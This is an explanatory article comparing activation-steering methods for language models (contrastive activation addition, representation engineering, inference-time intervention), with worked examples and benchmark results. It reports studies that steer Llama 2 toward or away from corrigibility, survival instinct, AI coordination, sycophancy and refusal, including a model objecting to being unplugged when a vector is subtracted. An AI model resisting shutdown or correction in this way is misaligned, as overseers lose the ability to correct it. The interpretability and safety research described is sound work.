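# Activation steering from contrastive examples, learned attributes and rollout returns: how the methods compare

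## What activation steering changes and where its directions come from

Activation steering changes how a trained neural network behaves while it runs, without altering its weights. The network processes an input as usual up to some intermediate point. Steering changes the numbers computed there, and the rest of the computation continues from the changed numbers. Usually the change is to add a list of numbers, scaled by a chosen multiplier, and removing the addition restores the original model. Most of the work concerns large language models, though researchers have also steered networks that play chess or control robots. The methods differ mainly in where the list of numbers comes from.

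### How a language model arrives at its next word

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the input "The film was", the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a fairly small model such as LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Inside a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, so the vector at "was" can hold information about "film". A feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "was" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.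 The software picks a token, perhaps "wonderful", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. They point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This is a large part of why steering is possible, because a vector added at a middle layer is available to every layer after it. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position, usually written h.

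A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to probabilities. A backward pass starts from one number computed from the output, such as the logarithm of the probability of "wonderful", and works back through the layers to find how much that number would change if each earlier quantity rose slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and uses it to change them, while some steering methods take it with respect to the activations and leave the weights unchanged.

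For example, suppose a model has a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of two words, and only the final scoring step remains. The first number is the score of "wonderful", the second is the score of "dull", and the third is unused. If the residual stream is h = (1, 1, 0), the scores are equal and each word has a probability of 50%. The gradient of the log-probability of "wonderful" is then (0.5, −0.5, 0), so raising the first number makes "wonderful" more likely, raising the second makes it less likely, and changing the third has no effect.

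### The additive edit and the choices it leaves open

The basic edit, in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, is

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number that may be negative. In the invented model, let v = (1, −1, 0) and α = 0.7. The activation becomes (1.7, 0.3, 0) and the probability of "wonderful" rises to about 80%. With α = −0.7 it falls to about 20%.

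The gradient predicts the effect of small edits. The log-probability changes by roughly α times the dot product of v with the gradient (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Here the dot product is 1, so the predicted change is α. At α = 0.1, the prediction is 0.1 and the true change is 0.095. At α = 0.7, the prediction is 0.7, which would put the probability slightly above one, while the true change is 0.47. The gradient describes the network only near the point where it was computed, and steering strengths in practice are often not small.

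The formula does not specify the layer, the token positions or the strength, and researchers choose these differently. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding αv at every token position at layer 40, chosen partly so that half the network remains to process the change. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network, and only at the last token of the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add it at the last prompt token and the tokens that follow.

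Strengths are hard to compare across papers because the length of v matters as much as α. *From Behavior to Mechanism* rescales v to length one. *Steering Awareness* leaves v as the difference between two average activations, without rescaling it. Sadeghi and Becker use a vector of length one but also multiply it by the length of h. A strength of 2 therefore moves the activation by two units in the first paper, by twice the distance between the two averages in the second, and by twice the activation's own length in the third.

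### How this differs from prompting and from changing weights

A prompt also changes activations, but only through its tokens. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), which presents an early method of adding vectors to a language model, lists the practical differences between prompting and steering. A user can increase α continuously, whereas changing a prompt means switching from one string to another, and the vector adds no text for the model to process. But prompting is more flexible and uses even fewer resources, and steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell only text input and output don't provide. The paper also conjectures that an added vector can produce combinations that no prompt would elicit, such as eloquent mathematical prose from a model trained only on text by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians.

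Fine-tuning trains a model's weights further on new examples. The same paper describes it as better understood and more flexible than steering but much more resource-intensive, and expresses doubt that activation edits can teach a model a new skill.

Steering differs less from changing weights than the definitions suggest. Suppose a layer adds Wx + b to the residual stream, where x is its internal input, W a matrix of weights and b a constant. If steering adds αv at every position, the total is Wx + (b + αv), which is what the layer would have added if its constant were b + αv. Weight changes can also be reversed. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Steering* that one can subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then scale that difference or remove it. Steering is still distinctive because it leaves the base weights untouched, and because a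 steering vector for one layer holds only as many numbers as the activation it modifies.

### Stored vectors and edits made for each response

Discussions of steering often conflate two distinctions, the first of which is when the edit is computed. A stored vector is computed once, saved, and added unchanged for every input. A per-response edit depends on the input, so it has to be computed again each time.

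PPLM, an early system for controlling generated text, edits each response separately by computing new gradients during generation and using them to adjust the activations. The activation after "The film was" differs from the activation after "The film was wonderful", and the gradient generally differs too. *WAQS* (2026) points out that a nonlinear scorer therefore requires recomputing the gradient at every generation step, which is the computation that stored vectors were meant to avoid.

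Methods that use gradients often edit each response separately, and those that use plain subtraction often store a vector for reuse, but neither pairing is necessary. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), which studies models that take audio as input, describes using extra forward passes to extract a separate vector for each test input. It also describes a variant that needs less compute, which averages differences over an outside dataset once and reuses the result. Policy gradient steering uses gradients but averages many of them into one stored vector.

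Some methods fall in between. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a method that applies steering vectors only to some inputs, and proposes another that picks the layer for each input. Even adding the same vector everywhere at the same strength has uneven effects, because the activations differ. In the invented model, α = 0.7 raises the probability of "wonderful" from 50% to 80% when h = (1, 1, 0), but only from 88% to 97% when h = (3, 1, 0).

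### Reading a property and controlling behaviour

The other distinction is between using a direction for probing and using it for steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. In its simplest form, it is a direction w that scores an activation h by the dot product wᵀh. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes probing as projecting the activation onto a direction to measure a concept, and steering as moving the activation along a direction to intervene on it.

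The third number in the invented model, which nothing uses, shows how a direction can predict a concept well but steer poorly. If that number records whether the text comes from a fan site, w = (0, 0, 1) would sort favourable reviews from hostile ones rather well, because fans mostly write favourable reviews. But adding any multiple of w leaves "wonderful" at exactly 50%. Real networks are less clear-cut, but Sadeghi and Becker give the same reason for expecting a gap: a direction can predict a concept through something correlated with it, even if another direction changes the model more effectively.

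There is a small algebraic trap here. Adding αw to h changes the probe's own score to

wᵀ(h + αw) = wᵀh + α‖w‖²

so with a positive α the score goes up every time, whatever the rest of the network does. A higher probe score at the edited layer is therefore no evidence that behaviour has changed. For that one has to look at the output, or, for small edits, at the dot product of the direction with the gradient of the output.

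The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions, which is why one direction might serve both to measure a feature and to steer it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a version by Park and colleagues that states measurement by a probe and modification by a steering vector as separate claims, then unifies them under a special way of measuring angles between activations. This theory covers only the last layer, whereas people mostly steer in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

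### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Methods that learn from a network's own behaviour use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an introduction to the field, defines a policy as the rule by which an agent decides what to do. Lambert's *Lecture 3*, from a course on training language models, treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model's distribution over next tokens as the policy. For example, the policy might give "wonderful" a 50% chance after "The film was".

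A rollout is one complete run of the policy, such as a whole game of chess or a finished review: "The film was dull at first, but I loved it." A reward is a number that scores a step, and the return is the total reward from a given decision onward,

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Say the review earns a reward of 1 at its last token if it is favourable overall, and nothing before that. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models according to Lambert, every token in the favourable review has a return of 1, and that includes "dull". With γ = 0.9, a token five steps before the end has a return of about 0.59. A value function is a trained estimate of the reward still to come. If three in ten continuations of "The film was dull" end up favourable, a good value function gives that beginning about 0.3.

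KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one. When steering moves the two-word model from 50/50 to 80/20, the KL divergence is about 0.22. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19, so the order matters. A move to 20/80 also gives 0.22, because KL divergence measures how much the output changed, not whether the change was the intended one. Sadeghi and Becker compute it on neutral sentences to measure side effects. Poupart and colleagues use it to choose α so that the policy's actions shift by a set amount.

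### Three sources of a direction

The simplest source of a direction is contrasting examples. Contrastive activation addition, for instance, runs the model on inputs that show the target behaviour and on inputs that show its opposite, then subtracts one average activation from the other. The second source is a learned attribute. This method trains an attribute model to score a property such as positive sentiment, then follows the gradient of that score with respect to the activations. The third source is the returns of rollouts, in which the network acts and receives rewards. The direction combines the activation changes that would have made each action more likely, weighted by the return that came after it.

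The source of a method's data does not determine how the method computes its steering direction. For example, someone can collect rollouts, sort them into successes and failures, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations. The examples come from the network's own behaviour, but the method is still contrastive, and no gradient connects the outcome to the actions that led to it.

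## Vectors from contrastive examples

In 2023, researchers published four methods for turning contrasting examples into a steering vector: Activation Addition, contrastive activation addition, representation engineering and inference-time intervention. None requires a backward pass through the model to find its vector. The methods need different data and use different rules to find the vector, and these rules can give very different results.

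Later work has mostly changed how the direction is used. Several methods catalogued in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) rotate activations or apply the edit in multiple steps, but still start from contrastive data. *Selective Steering* (2026), which describes one of the rotating methods, calls the difference between two average activations the most established way to build a steering vector.

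### One pair of prompts: Activation Addition

Activation Addition needs two short prompts, a layer and a coefficient. Take "Love" and "Hate". The user pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream as it enters the chosen layer. Subtracting one recording from the other gives

h_A = h(Love) − h(Hate)

The user then runs the model on the real prompt up to the same layer, adds c·h_A to the residual stream, and continues the run. The coefficient c corresponds to α. Because the subtraction happens position by position, h_A is a short sequence of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts. The user adds these vectors at the first token positions of the real prompt, and they influence later tokens only through attention.

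*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* gives many examples from GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With the Love−Hate vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The examples make the steering look better than it typically was, because the researchers showed the best of three completions for each vector and left out one vector of the twelve, which had produced unimpressive completions.

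A vector made from "weddings" minus a blank prompt, added at the best layer, put wedding-related words into over 90% of completions, against about 2% without steering. Steering also cut perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, to 0.875 of its original value on sentences from wedding-related documents and left it at 0.994 on the rest. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so the prompt helped about as much on the target topic but made predictions worse elsewhere.

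The film review task was to continue each review with the opposite sentiment. The Love−Hate vector raised LLaMA-3-8B's success at turning negative reviews positive from 42% to 67%, and at turning positive reviews negative from 14% to 27%. The text got worse, with its perplexity under a separate model rising from 6.1 to 15.2 in the negative-to-positive case. The effect on toxic text was small, a drop in the average toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108.

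Much of the effect of adding activations comes from what the earlier layers compute about the prompt's words. To test whether the method just inserts an extra word into the prompt, the researchers took the raw token vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions showed little or no extra anger. When the researchers instead added the difference between the two prompts' activations at layer 20, the completions became angry.

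"Love" minus "Hate" worked as a steering vector, but "Love" minus a blank prompt did not. A plausible reason is that the activation for "Love" also contains features unrelated to affection, such as being a capitalised English word at the start of a text, and subtracting "Hate" removes most of them because the two words share them. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences. A vector meant to make the model scream after the word "goose" also failed, which suggests that a conditional rule is harder to add than a topic or a mood.

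With a single pair, though, the vector also includes every accidental difference between the two prompts. The obvious remedy is to average over many pairs.

### Hundreds of questions: contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with multiple-choice questions. One question for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, tells the model that its developers would like it to speak more informally and asks whether it consents. Answer A consents and answer B refuses. The researchers make two copies of the question, append "(A" to one and "(B" to the other, and record the residual stream at the letter. Everything before the letter is identical. The steering vector for a layer is then

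v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where p is the question, c₊ the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour, c₋ the other letter, a(·) the activation at the letter, and N the number of questions.

When Panickssery and colleagues had the model continue after a supplied answer letter, it typically went on to justify that answer as if it had chosen it. After the sycophantic option, it agreed with the user even where it would normally disagree. So the activations at that single letter already contain something about which position the model's continuation will support.

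They also contain the letter itself, and a little algebra shows how averaging deals with that. Write the difference for question i as

dᵢ = v* + sᵢu + eᵢ

Here v* is the part due to the behaviour, u is the part due to A rather than B, sᵢ is +1 when the matching answer is A and −1 when it is B, and eᵢ is everything specific to question i. If the matching answer is A half the time, the u terms cancel. If the eᵢ are independent and average to zero, their contribution shrinks by a factor of √N, or about 20 for 408 questions. Differences unrelated to the behaviour do not shrink if they recur in every question, so if the matching answer were always longer and more polite, v would contain length and politeness too.

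Reading the wrong token can also spoil the data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses mean differences over a contrastive set of 204 prompts. It reports that a fixed position often landed on padding or the end-of-text marker, so the study instead located the closing parenthesis after the answer letter separately for each model.

To steer, Panickssery and colleagues rescale the vectors to the same length across behaviours, then add αv at every position after the user's prompt. They tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with seven behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (taking a small reward now over a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, they used between 290 and 1,000 questions to build the vector and 50 held-out questions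 to test it. They tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

The table gives the average probability of the matching answer in the 13B model, steered at layer 13. The last two columns add a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that tells the model to show the behaviour.

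| Behaviour | Questions used | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
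| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector raised six of the seven scores, some of them by a lot. The exception was sycophancy, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60, and from 0.69 to 0.62 in the 7B model. A drop of 0.03 on 50 questions may well be noise, but the vector did not raise the score. On open-ended questions, it raised the 7B model's average sycophancy grade, which GPT-4 assigned out of ten, from 0.58 to 1.26. Perhaps the vector captured something about the style of agreeing that matters less when the model only picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

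The label "survival instinct" is confusing because a higher score seems to mean less of a survival instinct. The system prompt meant to increase it tells the model that it does not care about survival, and GPT-4's grading instructions reserve the top grade for comfort with being switched off. In the published example, the model agrees to be unplugged when the vector is added and objects when it is subtracted.

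The vector alone beat the system prompt alone on four behaviours and did worse on three. Using both beat the prompt alone on five, but did slightly worse on sycophancy and refusal. Panickssery and colleagues also combined the vector with a system prompt instructing the model to do the opposite. In six of seven cases, the score was still higher than with neither. They tested only a few prompts and say that better ones might have had a larger effect.

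They also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions and graded open-ended answers. For five of the seven behaviours, fine-tuning alone moved the grade further in the intended direction than the vector alone did. The corrigibility grade rose from 2.8 to 6.5 with fine-tuning and to 4.7 with the vector. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model helped in some cases and hurt in others. It raised corrigibility to 7.3 but lowered refusal from 5.3 to 4.4.

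The sycophancy results were again strange, because the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic got a grade of zero. It also chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so the training probably failed even on multiple choice. Panickssery and colleagues instead describe the zero as a failure to generalise from multiple choice to free text. They did not tune the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, and they acknowledge that the vector would have added less to a better-tuned baseline. Making the vector took under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

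Panickssery and colleagues checked for side effects by running the steered 13B model on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, using ten questions from each of its 57 subjects. They cut each question down to two options and recorded the average probability of the correct one, which was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They conclude that steering does not significantly affect performance. That is fair for most of the vectors, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average by 0.06, nearly half of the unsteered model's 0.13 margin over chance. Larger multipliers also degraded the open-ended text, so the researchers limited them.

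### Principal components: representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, were at least as interested in reading a model's activations as in changing them. To find a direction, they first prompt the model using a template. For a concept such as happiness, they prompt the model to consider the amount of happiness in a passage, end the prompt just before the model would state the amount, and record the activation at the last token. For a behavior such as honesty, they place the same text after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and record the activations at each token of the response.

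They then form pairs, typically between 5 and 128, and subtract one activation from the other within each pair. For concepts, the pairing can be random, so nobody has to label which passage is happier. The direction is the first principal component of the normalised differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Its sign is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same line, so they need some labelled examples to determine which end is "more happy". To read the concept from a new activation, they take its dot product with this "reading vector".

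To control the model, one can add or subtract the reading vector, or project it out, which removes whatever component the activation has along it:

h ← h − (hᵀv / ‖v‖²) v

Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that detects a concept well may not control it. They tested this with utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. They built directions for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in five ways and used each to classify scenarios. They then added and subtracted each direction while the model completed 250 half-finished scenarios, and used a sentiment classifier to judge the results. They also removed each direction and measured how far accuracy fell. The weights of a logistic-regression probe classified the scenarios best but barely changed what the model wrote. The mean difference did best overall, and principal components also did well.

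Zou and colleagues also tested control on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, the 13B model scored 35.9% unsteered, 42.4% with a stored reading vector for honesty, and 54.0% with what they call a contrast vector. A contrast vector is computed separately for each input. The model processes the input once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and the difference between the resulting activations is used to steer the response. This takes more than three times the computation of an ordinary run. Another variant trains small additional weight matrices to imitate the contrast vector. It scored 47.5% with almost no extra computation per answer, but it is not steering in the sense of leaving the weights unchanged.

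Zou and colleagues note that with only a few examples, the first principal component sometimes captures a superficial feature of the sample, and accuracy then falls well below its usual level.

### Probes and attention heads: inference-time intervention

The three recipes so far take activations from the residual stream and usually add any stored vectors back to it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead works inside the attention step, which consists of several heads, small units that run in parallel. Each head moves its own information between tokens and adds its own vector to the residual stream. The method is based on the idea that only some heads have much to do with truthfulness, so it leaves the others unchanged.

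Li and colleagues paired each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions with its several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labeled question-answer pairs. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, they recorded the head's output at the last token of each pair, trained a probe on four-fifths of the data to tell true answers from false ones, and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and chose the top K, with K = 48 in their main search.

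For each selected head they needed a direction, and they considered both the probe's weights and the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers. The edit shifts the head's output along the chosen direction θ:

z ← z + ασθ

where z is the head's output before a matrix maps it back into the residual stream, and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along θ. Measuring the shift in standard deviations allows one α to serve for all the heads. The edit is the same at every generated token, so one can build it into the model's bias terms permanently.

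Li and colleagues compared directions using TruthfulQA's main score, which multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model cannot score well by always declining to comment. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% unsteered, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. They therefore used the mean difference as the steering direction in their final method, and used probes to choose which heads to edit.

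The method became known for its result on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but some of its gain in truthfulness came from saying less. Its share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers, fell from about 93% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy improved much less, from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca.

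These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested date from early 2023, fine-tuned GPT-3 models did the grading, and the benchmark covers one narrow kind of falsehood. Even then, prompting was competitive. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with example answers in the prompt, 43.5% with the intervention, and 51.4% with both. Li and colleagues also used the same directions on three other question sets, including MMLU, and found gains of 1.5 to 4.7 points.

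### An example in which the rules disagree

Suppose the activations have two numbers and three contrast pairs give the differences

(1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 0)

In all three pairs, the first number is 1 higher in the positive example. The second number rises in one pair, falls in another and stays the same in the third. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is the change all three pairs have in common.

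Principal component analysis ordinarily starts by subtracting the mean, which removes what the pairs have in common and leaves (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0). All the remaining variation is in the second number, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at a right angle to the mean difference. In the multiple-choice format, the second number might represent whether the matching answer was A or B, and steering along (0, 1) would then make the model favour one letter.

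Mixing the order of subtraction, as Zou and colleagues do, can prevent this. If each difference appears in both orders, such as (1, 3) and (−1, −3), the mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The squares of the first numbers then add up to 6 and those of the second to 36, so the component is still (0, 1). But if the shared part were 5 instead of 1, the sums would be 150 and 36, and the component would be (1, 0), which agrees with the mean difference. Keeping every difference in the same order would still give (0, 1), however large the shared part became. So the order of subtraction matters a great deal for principal components. The mean difference is the same however the examples are paired, because with equal numbers of examples on each side it equals the difference between the two sides' means.

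A probe can disagree for another reason. When two groups have the same spread in every direction, the weights that best separate them point along the mean difference. When some directions are noisier, the best weights (for bell-shaped groups with a common covariance Σ) are proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1), and the two numbers vary independently with variances of 1 and 9. The weights are then proportional to (1, 1/9). Paying little attention to the noisy number is sensible for classification. But the groups really do differ by 1 on it, and steering along the weights leaves most of that difference out. This may be part of why probe weights read well and steered poorly in the tests by Zou and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

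The rules also produce vectors of different lengths. The length of a mean difference is the distance between the two averages, while a principal component has unit length by convention. The length of a probe's weight vector depends on how long the probe is trained, and if the probe can separate the groups perfectly, its weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Rescaling a vector to the standard deviation along its direction doesn't recover the right length. If three negative examples are at 0 and three positive ones are at 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, which is half the distance needed to move from one group to the other.

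Papers set the sign and length of these vectors in different ways. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds vectors from the leading principal components of activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base model, sets the signs by hand, and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) picks the sign that correlates positively with the labels and gives every vector unit length, whichever rule produced it, so α alone determines how far steering moves the activations.

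### Im and Li's comparison of the rules

The original papers used different models, data and layers, so their results say little about which rule is best. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the rules with everything else held fixed, and began with a theorem. Suppose the aim is to add one vector v to every negative activation so that it lands as close as possible to its positive partner. The average squared error is

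L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

and its gradient with respect to v is 2v − 2E(h₊ − h₋). Setting this to zero gives v = E(h₊ − h₋), the mean difference. Since L is convex, this is the minimum.

In the two-number example, the average error is 7 without steering and 6 with the mean difference. Adding the principal component (0, 1) raises it to 8.

The theorem is correct, but it only restates the fact that an average minimises squared error. The error here is a distance between activations at one layer, and the theorem doesn't cover what the model writes. A mean difference can be optimal in this sense even when much of its length comes from numbers that the rest of the network ignores, like the fan-site number in the earlier film-review example.

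Im and Li also show where a probe's direction comes from. If training starts with all weights at zero, the first gradient step is

w = (η/4N) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

where η is the learning rate. This points exactly along the mean difference, and later steps then move away from it. A barely trained probe would therefore steer in almost the same direction as the mean difference.

They used the 7B Llama 2 Chat model at layer 13 and tested seven behaviours, four of which Panickssery and colleagues had also studied: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, refusal and survival instinct. They tested the mean difference, the principal component of the differences, the principal component of the activations themselves, and the weights of a classifier. They used a validation set to choose each method's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3.

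On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference gave the intended answer a higher probability than any other method did for all seven behaviours. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from about 6 percentage points for corrigibility (86 against 79) to about 25 for self-awareness (65 against 40). It was also best at steering the model away from each behaviour. When Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations, the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the mean difference and along the classifier's direction. They did not separate cleanly along the principal component of the differences, because the differences varied most in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that separates the examples. The multiple-choice format makes the answer letter a likely source of that variation.

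Results were more mixed for open-ended answers. Im and Li had GPT-4 grade the answers, then measured the gap in grades between adding and subtracting each vector. The mean difference produced the largest gap for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. The classifier's lead was sometimes large, at 7.6 points against 2.3 for corrigibility and 2.5 against 0.4 for wealth seeking.

These results may not show how the published methods rank. Im and Li label the classifier rule "ITI", after inference-time intervention, but Li and colleagues, who introduced that method, chose the mean difference over probe weights and edited selected attention heads rather than the residual stream. The rule labelled "RepE" always subtracts in the same order, so the principal component can miss what the differences have in common, whereas Zou and colleagues mix the order. Im and Li also found that the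 classifier's vector was much shorter than the mean difference, and they tried multipliers only up to 3, so some of its multiple-choice deficit may come from steering too weakly in a reasonable direction.

Still, other studies also favor the mean difference over probe weights. Zou and colleagues found that it worked better for utility, and Li and colleagues found the same for truthfulness after searching separately for the best strength of each direction. The mean difference also needs few samples. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds its mean-difference vectors from just 50 positive and 50 negative model-generated samples. It therefore makes sense to try the mean difference first, although the open-ended results are a reason to test a probe direction as well, at several strengths.

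Im and Li then looked only at the test questions that the unsteered model already got right. On these, the mean difference lowered the probability of the correct answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 points for one and by 53 for another, while the classifier's vector raised it slightly for all seven. The theorem gives a reason to expect such losses, because the mean difference is the best shift for moving negative examples to where the positive ones are, and an example that is already there gets the same push and can overshoot. The average therefore improved even though results got worse on a large share of the questions. More generally, the effect of contrastive vectors varies greatly from one input to the next.

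## When contrastive vectors work and when they fail

Averaging contrast pairs into one vector assumes that the behaviour lies along a single direction that all inputs share. That assumption has several parts:

- The differences between paired activations point in roughly the same direction. If they don't, they partly cancel, and the average may resemble none of them.
- The differences have similar lengths, so one strength suits most inputs.
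- Along the shared direction, the positive and negative activations lie far apart compared with the spread within each group.
- The direction has the same effect on new kinds of prompts as on the prompts that supplied the examples.

The first condition fails in the earlier example with the differences (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). Adding their average, (1, 0), still leaves two of the three negative examples 3 units away from their positive partners.

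### Effects on individual questions

Steering can work well on average and still backfire on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases by applying contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the datasets concern a model's personality, its opinions, or behaviours relevant to the risks of advanced AI, such as seeking power or wanting to avoid being shut down.

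For each question, they computed

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that matches the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is a token's score before the softmax. They measured m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising the multiplier by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by e², or about 7. A negative slope means that the vector makes the matching answer less likely, and Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable.

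Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some questions with negative slopes. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative. In some datasets, such as the one on myopic reward, the slopes fell into two separate clusters.

The answer format was part of the explanation. Steering often worked better when the matching answer was A than when it was B, or the reverse, and usually better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No", even though the training data contained equal numbers of each. Balancing the data cancels the letter out of the average only if the letter contributes the same amount to the activation whichever answer it stands for. Otherwise, some of the letter's contribution stays in the vector.

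A small remainder can reverse a vector's effect on many questions. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 because of the behaviour, and also raises A relative to B by 1.5. The slope is then 2.5 when the matching answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. If each answer matches on half of the questions, the average slope is 1, but half of the questions move the wrong way and the slopes form two clusters.

The favoured option was B in one corrigibility dataset and A in one self-awareness dataset. Correcting for the model's initial preference for a letter doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. The format also left much of the variation unexplained in many datasets.

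Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and found the same layer, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failures.

The exact proportions may not carry over to newer models or to free text, but researchers still use the measure. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) computes the same kind of slope for each dataset and layer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a stricter check for format bias. The check fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before testing on any other way of encoding the answers, and uses random vectors of the same length as a comparison.

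### What the training pairs predict

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looks for signs, in the activations used to build a vector, that a behaviour will steer badly. The study used 36 datasets of the same kind and the 7B Llama 2 Chat model, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all the test questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the dataset.

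One predictor of success was how closely the contrastive pairs agreed in direction. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. This similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Datasets with a higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

Disagreement also shows up in the vector's length, because differences that point in different directions cancel. Braun compared the average length of the differences with the length of their average:

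E‖d‖ / ‖E d‖ ≥ 1

The ratio equals 1 only when all the differences point the same way. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference is therefore about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

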